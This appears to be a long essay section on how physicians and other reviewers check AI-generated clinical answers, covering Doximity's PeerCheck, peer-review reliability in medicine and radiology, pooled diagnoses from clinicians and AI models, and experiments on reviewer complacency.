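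For a general clinical question, the physician has no such record to compare the answer with. Ashoo divides checking an AI's answer into three steps. The physician confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the claims, then that the AI interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The first step is straightforward, but the last can take so long that the physician might as well have answered the question without AI.

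### How PeerCheck works

A specialist could save colleagues effort by checking an answer once for all of them to use. Doximity, an online professional network that counts more than 85% of American physicians as members, is trying this with a programme called PeerCheck. The company's AI tool, Doximity Ask (formerly DoxGPT), answers clinical questions and cites its sources. Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, announced the programme in December 2025 in *PeerCheck™* (Topol, 2025) and edits it with Regina Benjamin, a former US Surgeon General.

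PeerCheck focuses on the questions that physicians most often ask or most need answered, according to Doximity's guide for reviewers. The company asks reviewers to examine the AI's answers in their own field. Mullie (2026) explains in *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions* that they consider accuracy, the quality of the evidence, safety and possible bias. They can also add practical tips. Once a reviewer validates an answer, their name appears above it with a link to their profile, and readers can see the date of the latest review. Reviewers can later have their names removed. Doximity accepts responsibility for the published text and tells reviewers they will not be held liable.

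On Doximity's (2026) February earnings call, chief executive Jeff Tangney described the reviewers as "the actual experts and authors cited by the AI for each question". An author can tell almost at once whether an answer misreports their own trial, much as Chris Rudge could tell that a colleague had never written the book attributed to them in Deloitte's report. But they may be a poor judge of whether the trial deserves as much weight as the answer gives it.

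Some reviewers may not fit Tangney's description. Topol's announcement and Benjamin's (2026) *The Art and Science of Medicine With Peer-Reviewed AI* both invited physicians to volunteer. Doximity approached the urologist Joshua Cohn, one of the earliest reviewers, as a respected specialist. Fox Chase Cancer Center's *Doximity Ask AI May Be Smart, but Trusted Answers Still Depend on* reports that Cohn and others evaluated difficult questions that no formal guidelines cover. Specialist knowledge is most valuable on such questions, but specialists are also most likely to disagree about them.

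Doximity's guide doesn't mention payment for reviews. The company did offer shares worth 1,999 US dollars to physicians who attended its *2026 Medical AI Summit*, where Topol and Benjamin were to speak about PeerCheck. It said it wanted them to have a stake in its success, and that a gift of 2,000 dollars would have required a tax form. An attendee who accepted the shares and also reviews answers has a financial interest in the product. Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity inks partnerships with Aledade, Photon as it ramps up AI spending* (2026) reports that the company also planned to start earning money from drug marketers through its AI search tool. There is no evidence that this has affected a reviewed answer, but it is a good reason to publish reviewers' financial interests beside their names.

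### What a reviewer's name covers

A reviewer approves one text, but an AI model normally writes a new one each time. Tangney said on the May earnings call that a physician who refreshes the page gets a different answer (Doximity, 2026). PeerCheck can solve this problem for questions that have a stored, reviewed answer. But suppose a specialist has approved an answer about the usual dose of a drug, and a physician then asks about a patient who has kidney failure and takes two other medicines. The model has to write a new answer that no specialist has seen.

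Reviewers can't check every new answer. In April 2026, users of Doximity's AI search and note-taking tools averaged 31 queries each. At that rate, just 100,000 users would make 3.1 million queries in a month, whereas reviewers had completed just over 50,000 reviews by June. Those reviews may be enough to cover the most common questions. Unusual questions are less likely to have a reviewed answer, and they are often the ones where a physician would most want a second opinion.

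Medical evidence also changes. According to Mullie, Doximity removes outdated guidelines from the library that its AI searches. The company has not explained what prompts a new review of an answer that relied on a removed guideline, or whether an approval lapses when somebody edits the text. The review date helps only readers who know that the guideline has changed since then. Software projects face the same problem when a contributor changes code after a reviewer has approved it, and GitHub lets projects cancel the approval automatically. PeerCheck could similarly remove reviewers' names whenever the text or a cited guideline changes, until the reviewers approve the answer again.

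Doximity's guide also doesn't explain what happens when a reviewer rejects an answer. If readers see only approvals, an answer that two specialists rejected and a third accepted looks the same as one that everybody accepted. When one approval is enough to pass an answer, extra reviewers weaken the check. For example, if three reviewers separately assess a faulty answer and each has a 70% chance of rejecting it, there is a 66% chance that at least one approves it (1 − 0.7³). Nothing suggests that Doximity keeps asking reviewers until one approves, but readers can't rule it out unless the company publishes the rejections.

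Other physicians also read the approved answers, and some earn continuing education credit for it. Doximity's instructions require them to read the full text and answer questions about how it might affect their practice. This could bring many more experts to each answer. However, people reading to learn are probably less critical than people asked to find faults. The readers would be a better check if they could also earn credit for reporting a genuine mistake.

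### Review counts and evidence of accuracy

By June 2026, more than 11,000 physicians had taken part in PeerCheck, averaging four or five reviews each. In February, when the programme had 10,000 physicians, Tangney told investors that it was bigger than the largest companies in the industry and that a reviewer's name at the top of an answer meant trust (Fierce Healthcare, *Doximity CEO bullish on winning the AI market in 2026*, 2026). The product has also spread quickly. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) gives the number of organisations that had bought Doximity's AI tools by November.

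These counts show that many physicians have looked at answers, but not how many errors they found or missed. Doximity has published some evidence about the quality of the answers.

| Doximity's evidence | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians compared it with another AI tool, November 2025 to January 2026 | 1,315 comparisons | 61% preferred Doximity's answer |
| Trainee physicians compared it with its nearest competitor, early 2026 | 4,700 trainees | Preferred two to one |
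| Physicians rated answers without knowing their source, reported in June 2026 | 50 real clinical interactions | Average of 4.6 out of 5 |

The two comparisons measured what physicians preferred. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) describes the first, in which paid participants gave reasons that included clearer tables, faster responses and fewer advertisements. In 67% of cases, they judged the two answers nearly the same or one only a bit better. Biro's experiment showed that a favourable opinion does not guarantee accuracy.

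The blinded ratings come closer to measuring accuracy, because they covered clinical correctness and whether the cited sources supported the text. But 50 cases are too few to rule out a rare, dangerous mistake. Even if none of the answers had contained one, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Mullie acknowledges that the sample was small and the results preliminary. The ratings also didn't compare answers before and after review, so they don't measure what PeerCheck added.

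In October 2026 Doximity announced that it had outranked leading general-purpose AI models in an independent study of clinical safety by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. A good ranking is evidence that the product as a whole works well, but it shows little about how much the reviewers contribute, because Doximity's tool also has a curated library and a built-in drug reference that general-purpose models lack. There appears to be no independent evaluation of PeerCheck itself. Researchers could run one with planted errors, as in the trial suggested for lesson plans.

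PeerCheck reviewers have several advantages over the physicians in Biro's experiment. They work in their own specialty, they presumably have no queue of patients waiting for a reply, and their names will appear on the result. They should catch more than a third of the errors, but nobody has published the share they actually catch.

### When physicians judge one another's cases

Physicians reviewed one another's work long before AI. After a death or a serious complication, a hospital may ask a colleague to read the patient's chart and judge whether the care was good enough. In *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care*, Goldman (1992) reviewed studies in which several physicians judged the same cases, and concluded that the physicians agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

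Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, show that one physician's review can settle little about whether a death was preventable. Fourteen trained specialists in internal medicine made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American hospitals for military veterans. They rated about 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable. When one reviewer gave that rating, the next reviewer agreed only 16% of the time and judged the death definitely not preventable 18% of the time. The first rating carried some information, since 16% is well above 6%, but a hospital that relied on it alone would usually have acted on a view the next reviewer did not share.

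Judging whether a death was preventable is harder than judging most clinical answers. The reviewer has to imagine what would have happened under better care, and knowing that the patient died may colour that judgment. Two specialists would surely agree more often about whether an answer gives the right dose of a common antibiotic. The questions Cohn reviewed that had no guidelines probably fall between these extremes in difficulty. When one specialist approves an answer to such a question, it may show only that some experts share that view.

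### Radiology's experience with scores

Radiologists have tried to make peer review routine. When they read a new scan, they often compare it with the patient's earlier scans, so they can check a colleague's earlier report. In RADPEER, a programme the American College of Radiology has run since the early 2000s, they record the result as a score. In the current version, a 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, a 2 means the colleague missed something difficult, and a 3 means the colleague missed something a radiologist should find most of the time.

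RADPEER typically finds discrepancies in around 3% of reports or fewer. Blind rereading has produced much higher figures. Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues (2010), in *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography (CT) Interpretation*, asked three experienced radiologists to reread scans without seeing the original reports. Their new readings differed in a major way from the original in 26% of cases when a colleague had reported the scan, and in 32% when they were unknowingly rereading their own.

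Scans of the abdomen and pelvis are complex, while RADPEER also covers simpler images, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Seeing the first report probably also leads reviewers to agree with it. But some of the gap probably comes from radiologists noticing discrepancies and not recording them. The reviewer and the reviewed often work in the same department, a bad score can feel like an accusation, and the roles may be reversed the next week. Reviewers who only have to meet a quota can also choose easy cases and score them all as 1. A department's low discrepancy rate may therefore mean that its radiologists are excellent or that they are reluctant to criticize each other.

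*Peer Feedback, Learning, and Improvement* (Larson, Donnelly and colleagues, 2017) argued that scoring turned radiologists against one another and their managers. It recommended what radiologists now call peer learning. Colleagues send one another instructive cases, including good catches and misses, and the department discusses them without scoring anyone. The American College of Radiology now accepts peer learning as an alternative to scored review when it accredits a practice.

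Peer learning removes a reason to hide mistakes, but people choose the cases because they are instructive, so a department can't use them to tell how often its radiologists are wrong or whether they are improving. For that, somebody would still need to reread a random sample of scans without seeing the first report.

PeerCheck avoids part of this problem because a specialist who rejects an AI's answer doesn't embarrass a colleague. But its reviewers, like RADPEER's, see the answer before forming their own view. Doximity could measure the effect by asking some specialists to answer the question themselves before they see the AI's answer.

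### Agreement about AI answers

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models, gives an idea of how well physicians agree when they grade AI answers. The researchers worked with 262 physicians to write criteria for good answers in 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might require an answer to tell the user to seek emergency care or to ask for a missing detail. For some widely applicable criteria, several physicians independently judged whether the same AI answer met them.

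The researchers used these judgments to test GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as an automated grader. They scored how well its verdicts matched the physicians', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing gets about 0.5 at best. They also scored each physician against the others. GPT-4.1 got 0.71 overall and outscored the average physician in five of the seven subject areas. The average physician therefore probably agreed with colleagues no more than GPT-4.1 did, and both scored well below 1.

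These physicians had an easier task than PeerCheck's reviewers in one respect, because each criterion covered a single feature of the answer. A reviewer who approves a whole answer has to judge the dose, the evidence, the warnings and any omissions, then combine those judgments into one decision. Two reviewers can reach the same decision for different reasons, or disagree because one cares more about a missing warning. If Doximity published a separate verdict on each point, readers would at least know which parts of an answer a specialist had examined.

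Two physicians, like two teachers, can disagree without either being wrong, for example about whether an answer should mention a rare side effect. But a reader who sees one physician's name above an answer can't tell whether nearly every specialist would have approved it or only half would. Finding out would require at least a second specialist to judge the answer without seeing the first one's verdict.

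## Pooling the independent judgments of clinicians

Researchers have collected opinions on the same patient from as many as nine clinicians, none of whom saw the others' answers, and measured the effect of combining them. The results are some of the strongest evidence that a group of practitioners can outperform its individual members. But the clinicians in these studies came up with their own answers, whereas in most review of AI-generated work, including PeerCheck, reviewers see the AI's answer first.

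### Nine opinions on one case

The Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx) runs an online platform where physicians and medical students practise on teaching cases. A user reads about the patient's symptoms and test results, enters one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and then learns the answer. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues analysed 1,572 cases with at least ten respondents each. Nearly 80% of the users were students or physicians still in training. For each case, the researchers picked one respondent at random as the individual and formed groups of two to nine from the others.

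The group members never met. The researchers combined the members' lists afterwards, giving one point to a person's first diagnosis, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third. The three diagnoses with the most points became the group's list. A person or a group counted as right if the correct diagnosis was in their top three.

In an invented example, a patient has chest pain and breathlessness caused by a blood clot in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism). Three physicians, A, B and C, each list three diagnoses.

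| Diagnosis | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 1/3 | – | 1.33 |
| Heart attack | – | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| Heart failure | 1/2 | – | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| Pericarditis | 1/3 | 1/2 | – | 0.83 |

The group's first choice was correct, although A never thought of it and C ranked it second. A and C each chose a different wrong answer as the most likely cause, so neither answer got enough points to win.

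Suppose the next patient has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery that is easy to mistake for a heart attack.

| Diagnosis | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.17 |
| Aortic dissection | 1 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Pericarditis | – | 1/2 | – | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia | – | – | 1/3 | 0.33 |

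B and C made the same mistake, and the group repeats it. Anyone who acted on the first choice would have done better to follow A. By Barnett's main measure the group still counts as right, because dissection came third on its list. But if A had ranked dissection last, behind heart attack and pulmonary embolism, dissection would have dropped off the group's list, and the group would have counted as wrong even though A counted as right.

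In the real data, pooling helped more often than it hurt. Individuals were right in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in 75.0%, groups of five in 80.3% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Adding a second opinion raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, while going from five opinions to nine raised it by about 5.

Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when Barnett and colleagues counted only each person's first choice and the group's first choice. This comparison removes the advantage of longer lists, which could have produced some of the gain because a group has more diagnoses to choose from than a person who entered only one.

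Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. On 166 such cases, specialists were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for groups of two non-specialists and 85.5% for groups of nine. This doesn't show that two non-specialists can replace a specialist, because the specialists did barely better than individual non-specialists (63.9%) on these cases.

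Teaching cases are also tidier than real patients, because somebody has already collected the relevant facts and knows the answer. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard et al., 2024) found a benefit in general practice too. Neither result shows that patients would recover sooner, which depends on what their physicians do with the list.

### When the best member does better alone

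A group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. Ralf Kurvers and others tested this in 2016 with over 20,000 judgments that more than 140 doctors had made about possible breast and skin cancers. They combined the judgments by majority vote and, separately, by following the most confident doctor. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* reports that the group beat its best member only when the doctors were about equally accurate, and that this held for groups of different sizes.

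A calculation with three doctors shows why. It assumes a yes-or-no question and independent errors, as Condorcet's theorem does.

| Accuracy of the three doctors | Majority vote | Best doctor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70% and 75% | 80.5% | 75% |
| 60%, 60% and 90% | 79.2% | 90% |

A majority vote of three doctors can be less accurate than the best doctor alone, because the two weaker doctors outvote the best one when they are both wrong. If the weaker two are each right 70% of the time and all three judge independently, the majority beats the best doctor only if that doctor is right less than about 84% of the time. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its doctors are before it decides whether to pool their opinions or ask the best one.

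Pooling also makes the result depend less on which doctor a patient sees. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (2021), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that pooling five experts' decisions cut the variation in catch rates by 52% for breast cancer and 54% for skin cancer.

Following the most confident person instead of the majority can also fail. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) found that people's confidence reflected how widely others shared their answer, not whether it was correct. When most people were wrong, following the more confident of two people gave worse results than relying on the better of the two. In the aortic dissection case, B and C might well have been surer than A.

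People who judge separately can still make the same mistakes. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, reports that participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time and that majority voting raised this to 70.5%. If their errors had been independent, it would have risen to 75.6%, based on the Condorcet calculation for three people. Shared mistakes therefore eliminated about two-thirds of the possible gain. Participants who had AI help while they made their diagnoses shared fewer mistakes and gained more from pooling, so AI advice does not always lead people to make the same mistakes.

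Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that pooled readings of mammograms caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. But more readers also cost more, and Radiology Business' *Collective intelligence* reports that the gains levelled off at about nine readers. Wolf and colleagues suggested that many mammograms are clear enough to need only two.

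### Colleagues who see one another's estimates

Combining lists after the fact doesn't improve anyone's own judgment. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would correct themselves if they saw what others thought. They recruited 2,941 clinicians through a phone app and gave them descriptions of patients, such as one who might be about to have a serious heart problem. Each clinician estimated the patient's risk from 0 to 100 and chose a treatment.

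The researchers ran 84 trials of up to 40 clinicians each. In 56 of the trials, they connected each clinician anonymously to four others. The clinicians first answered alone. Then, in each of two more rounds, they saw the average risk estimate of those four and could revise their own. They never saw anyone else's choice of treatment. In the other 28 trials, clinicians also answered three times but saw nobody else's estimate.

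Accuracy, measured by how close the estimates came to the correct risk, rose from 76.8% to 79.3% among clinicians working alone and from 76.3% to 81.3% in the networks. Seeing colleagues' estimates added 2.5 points to the improvement clinicians made by reconsidering the case twice on their own. The gain was among clinicians whose first estimates were furthest from the correct risk.

| Clinicians, by accuracy of first estimate | Change when working alone | Change in a network |
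|---|---|---|
| Most accurate quarter | −2.6 points | −3.2 points |
| Second quarter | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Third quarter | +3.5 | +6.8 |
| Least accurate quarter | +8.7 | +16.9 |

People who make an unusually bad first guess tend to do better next time anyway, which may explain much of the 8.7-point gain among those working alone. The network itself added 8.2 points for this quarter of clinicians, measured as the difference between the gains with and without a network, or 14.5 points by the researchers' comparison of whole trials. The best clinicians lost little by being in a network, because people with accurate estimates revised them less and the others moved towards those estimates.

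The effect on treatment is less certain. The share of clinicians choosing the correct treatment rose by 7.3 points in the networks and 4.3 points among those working alone. But the network clinicians started slightly behind, and both groups appear to have finished at about 51% after three attempts, based on an average of the four quarters.

Centola and colleagues gave every participant the same number of connections, so no one person could sway the whole group. In hospitals, people often defer to a few senior colleagues. The researchers warn that this deference can spread a senior colleague's mistake, so their result may not carry over to an ordinary case conference.

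### Groups that include AI models

If shared mistakes limit what extra physicians add, a useful new member would make different mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tried adding AI models to groups of physicians. They used 2,133 Human Dx cases with 40,762 physician responses, and asked five models to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case. The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all far weaker than models from late 2026.

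Software first matched different names for the same disease. It then added up points much as Barnett's team had, but gave more weight to contributors who had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had answered too few cases to be rated individually.

Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five combined beat 85% of physicians. But mixed groups of physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, usually helped slightly.

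The table shows how much the mistakes differed, using the model that missed the fewest diagnoses. Its figures are calculated from the study's rounded percentages, and a diagnosis counts as found if it was anywhere in the top five.

| In 100 cases, who found the correct diagnosis? | One physician and the model | Five pooled physicians and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 59 |
| Only the model | 25 | 7 |
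| Only the physician or physicians | 10 | 19 |
| Neither | 24 | 15 |

The model missed 34 diagnoses. A single physician, although less accurate overall, found 10 of them, and five physicians found 19. The errors were still far from independent. If they had been independent, one physician and the model would both have missed about 17 diagnoses instead of 24, so some cases were hard for both. The comparison also somewhat favors the model, because the model always gave five diagnoses while a physician could stop at one.

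Mixed groups also benefited because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong disease first, whereas two models did so more often. In a points system, different wrong answers each get a few points, while the correct diagnosis gets points from several contributors. This is how the group reached the correct diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. A panel of only AI models is more likely to agree on a wrong diagnosis, as B and C did when they both chose heart attack.

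Zöller and colleagues caution that the improvement is probably an upper limit for ordinary practice. Human Dx may choose cases for their teaching value, which would leave out many simple cases that nobody gets wrong.

### Whether physicians still help a stronger model

The best model in Zöller's study gained least from adding physicians, which suggests that today's models would gain even less. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with models from 2026. A repeat would take fairly little work, since the physicians' answers already exist and only the new models would have to diagnose the cases.

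The weight physicians should get depends on how much more accurate the model is than they are. Suppose each physician is right 65% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and everyone's errors are independent. The odds that one physician is right are then about 1.9 to 1, and these odds multiply when physicians agree. Two physicians who disagree with the model have combined odds of 3.4 to 1, which outweighs a model that is right 70% of the time (2.3 to 1). Outweighing a model that is right 90% of the time (9 to 1) takes four physicians. A majority vote between that model and two physicians would be right only 83% of the time, less often than the model alone.

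This calculation understates the value of physicians in open-ended diagnosis, where two people who separately name the same uncommon disease are unlikely to have done so by chance. Adding a few physicians to a current model might therefore still improve accuracy, provided the pool weights each contributor suitably.

Work outside medicine shows how hard it is to get that benefit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared a model with committees of three people on questions about AI safety. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. Always picking the right answer when either had it would have scored more than ten points above both, but the methods researchers tried for choosing between them added little. Still, errors were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two models (0.60).

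*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a wider gap, with GPT-5-mini scoring about 19 points higher than the human participants. Combining human and AI judgments brought only modest gains, although the two again made different mistakes. The participants were members of the public, so physicians judging medical cases might contribute more.

A fair test should compare a model with a group of physicians as well as with individuals. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* found that a language model beat individual radiologists at naming the main diagnosis from written reports on bones, joints and muscles. Once the researchers pooled the radiologists' answers, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

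### Separate answers compared with AI advice

In pooling, the human and the AI answer the same question separately, while a reviewer of AI work sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. Four were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy. The others included fake videos and misleading headlines.

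*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tested a rule of the same name for combining human and AI judgments. One person and the AI separately give a yes-or-no answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of the three, but the second person reviews only the disputed cases, which made up 22% to 49% of the total. The rule needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote of people and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

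Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results from judgments that people had already made without AI. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten sets, by 4.45 points overall. People who got advice mostly stuck to their own view. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched 34% of the time, whereas a second person working separately sided with the AI 71% of the time.

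The tree did worse when the AI was wrong. People who had been right on their own kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them, but the second person in the tree rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 100 decisions, the tree would therefore decide correctly in about eight more of the cases where the AI was right than people with advice would, and in about three fewer of the cases where the AI was wrong. The tree is the better choice unless wrongly accepting the AI's answer does about three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. In cancer screening, the relative harm depends on whether the AI's mistake is a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy.

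The second person's accuracy also matters. When one of the most accurate people in the study settled the disputes, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and 5.6 points for the strongest. When one of the least accurate people settled them, the tree did slightly worse than AI advice. A clinic could save its best diagnostician for cases where a junior colleague and the AI disagree.

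These methods only work when answers are short enough to compare. Software can match two names for the same disease, but it can't take a majority vote of three lesson plans or three replies to a worried parent. Reviewers of longer work could still answer the main question before reading the draft. If a physician in Biro's experiment had first read only the parent's message and written down the most likely causes, they would have had a separate judgment to compare with the draft about a stomach bug.

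## Experiments on sharing a check with a colleague or a machine

In most of the pooling studies, clinicians worked alone and researchers combined their answers afterwards. In the workplace, reviewers usually know that a colleague or an AI is checking the same item, which may make them less careful. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory with simulated factory and hospital tasks, where they can count every check and every missed fault.

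### Two people monitoring one system

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants did sums to order chemicals, worked valves to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that issued 144 reports on the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a report, they had to open two instrument readings. The system never made a mistake, but participants believed it could.

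Some people did all this alone. Others thought the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

| Who checked | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| One member of a pair | 85 (59%) |
| Either member of a pair | 125 (87%) |
| Either of two people, if both checked as often as someone working alone | 137 (95%) |

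The last row is a calculation that assumes the two people choose independently which reports to check. Sharing the task cut each person's checks by a quarter, which removed about half of the pair's potential gain. The remaining gain of 13 reports was not statistically significant, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two similar experiments in which the automation sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two members of a pair did no better than one person.

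The drop in individual effort doesn't fully explain that result. Suppose someone working alone catches 60% of failures and each member of a pair catches 45%. If their misses are independent, the pair catches about 70% by the catch-rate formula. With the same 25% drop, a pair does worse than one person only if that person would catch more than about 89% alone. So either people working alone caught nearly everything, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

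### A person working after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested a machine as the partner. They analysed the work of 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board the student uncovered and how long it took.

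Some students worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot had inspected the boards first, and saw red squares around the defects it had supposedly found. The squares marked every defect in the first 240 images, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 images had no square.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85%), while students working after the robot found 3.3 (66%). Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and took about the same time, speeding up from 19 seconds per image to 11, so measuring only reviewing time would not have revealed the difference. The students with the robot were apparently still looking in the right places but paying less attention to what they saw, so in the formula *a* stayed the same and *p* fell.

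The evidence for this drop is fairly weak because it rests on five defects per student. The difference is significant on a one-sided test, which the researchers could justify because they had predicted its direction, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

A student and the robot together caught more defects than a student alone, even though students paid less attention when working with the robot. The robot marked 19 of the last 24 defects and students found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 22 (93%), assuming students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 19 of the 24 (80%). If students with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been about 23.

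### Double checks that worked

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) found a much larger benefit from a second person. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. In one experiment, partners couldn't see each other's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first.

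| Measure | Marks hidden | Marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 60 | 57 |
| Seconds per image, working alone | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Seconds per image, both partners added together | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Targets found by one person alone | 40% | 36% |
| Targets found by a pair | 71% | 67% |
| False alarms in 320 images, one person alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| False alarms in 320 images, a pair | 3.0 | 4.3 |

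When the marks were hidden, nobody reduced their effort, and pairs found slightly more than the 64% of targets expected from two people working independently. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image when the marks were visible, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But the second inspectors didn't do significantly worse than people working alone, so the pair found far more targets than one person.

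The result with visible marks is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers scripted the marks to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then stop, and the figures for targets cover only the final quarter. They also combined the targets second inspectors found with those found by first inspectors whose marks the second inspectors had never seen. Real first inspectors found fewer than half the targets, so a real second inspector would have had less reason to relax.

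These pairs did so well partly because a single inspector missed most of the targets, which left many for a partner to find. Even if each partner had found only 30% of the targets, 25% fewer than the 40% an inspector found alone, the pair would still have found 51%. Participants also had only one task. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, participants had several tasks at once, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less. A physician with a queue of patient messages, or a maintainer with a queue of pull requests, probably works in conditions closer to that earlier experiment.

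### Why people check less

One reason is that people come to trust a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call the result learned carelessness. In the circuit-board experiment, students saw 72 correctly marked defects before the robot missed one. But it's unclear from that experiment how much of the drop came from trust, because the red squares may also have drawn students' eyes away from the rest of the board.

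Trust in a colleague has a similar effect, and the chemical plant experiment isolates it better. Everyone in that experiment monitored the same flawless system, so only the supposed partner can explain why people in pairs checked less. Cymek cites a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

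People also check less when errors are rare. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and exposes 60% of faults. On average, a reviewer will find a fault after about 83 minutes if one item in five is faulty, but only after about 56 hours if one in 200 is. People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, according to research on airport baggage screening and on breast screening, where only three to five women in a thousand have cancer. As AI models improve, reviewers of their work will find fewer errors and may become worse at noticing those that remain.

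### What keeps people checking

Individual feedback has the most direct experimental support. In the 2018 experiments, some people working in pairs expected feedback on their own performance. They monitored the system and found failures about as well as people working alone, and together each pair found more failures than one person working alone. The feedback came only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to have this effect.

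GitHub's approvals and Doximity's reviewed answers already carry the reviewer's name, but the name shows only who gave the approval. Participants in the experiment expected somebody to measure their performance. Platforms could come closer to that by tracing later bug fixes or corrections to the people who approved the work and telling them privately.

Knowing that a colleague will see the result might also help. In the mammogram experiment with visible marks, first inspectors spent more time per image than people working alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

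Hiding the first result prevented loafing in the mammogram experiment, but pairs found about as many targets when the first person's marks were visible. Cymek also cites a Dutch breast-screening study in which hiding the first radiologist's verdict led to marginally more cancers being detected and slightly more false alarms. The evidence therefore supports keeping judgments separate to guard against complacency, but it does not show that doing so always catches much more.

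Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags so that screeners see threats more often and the airport can measure how many each screener catches. Cymek suggests using fake targets in other inspection work but did not test the idea. Planting faults in real code or medical answers would be risky, because a fault that every reviewer missed could reach users unless the system removed it automatically.

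These experiments lasted at most a couple of hours and mostly involved students who knew that researchers were studying them. Complacency may be worse in a job that lasts for years, and a promise of feedback may lose its effect if nothing ever follows from it.

### When a draft looks finished

A reviewer can also check work less carefully because it looks good. The software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to evaluate a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two serious flaws. It would create a self-help website without a plan to get employees to use it, and it would measure success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests.

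Each person saw one of three versions at random: rough notes, notes polished by AI, or the polished notes with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Readers of the unlabelled polished notes were 22% less likely than readers of the rough notes to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. Yet they spent 62% longer on the review, so time spent was a poor guide to how much people noticed, as it was with the circuit boards.

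The label and the request for feedback almost eliminated the effect. The share of readers who thought the polished proposal was close to final fell from 37% to 21%. Polish made little difference to how many flaws managers and people over 45 found, but younger and entry-level employees found far fewer when the proposal was polished.

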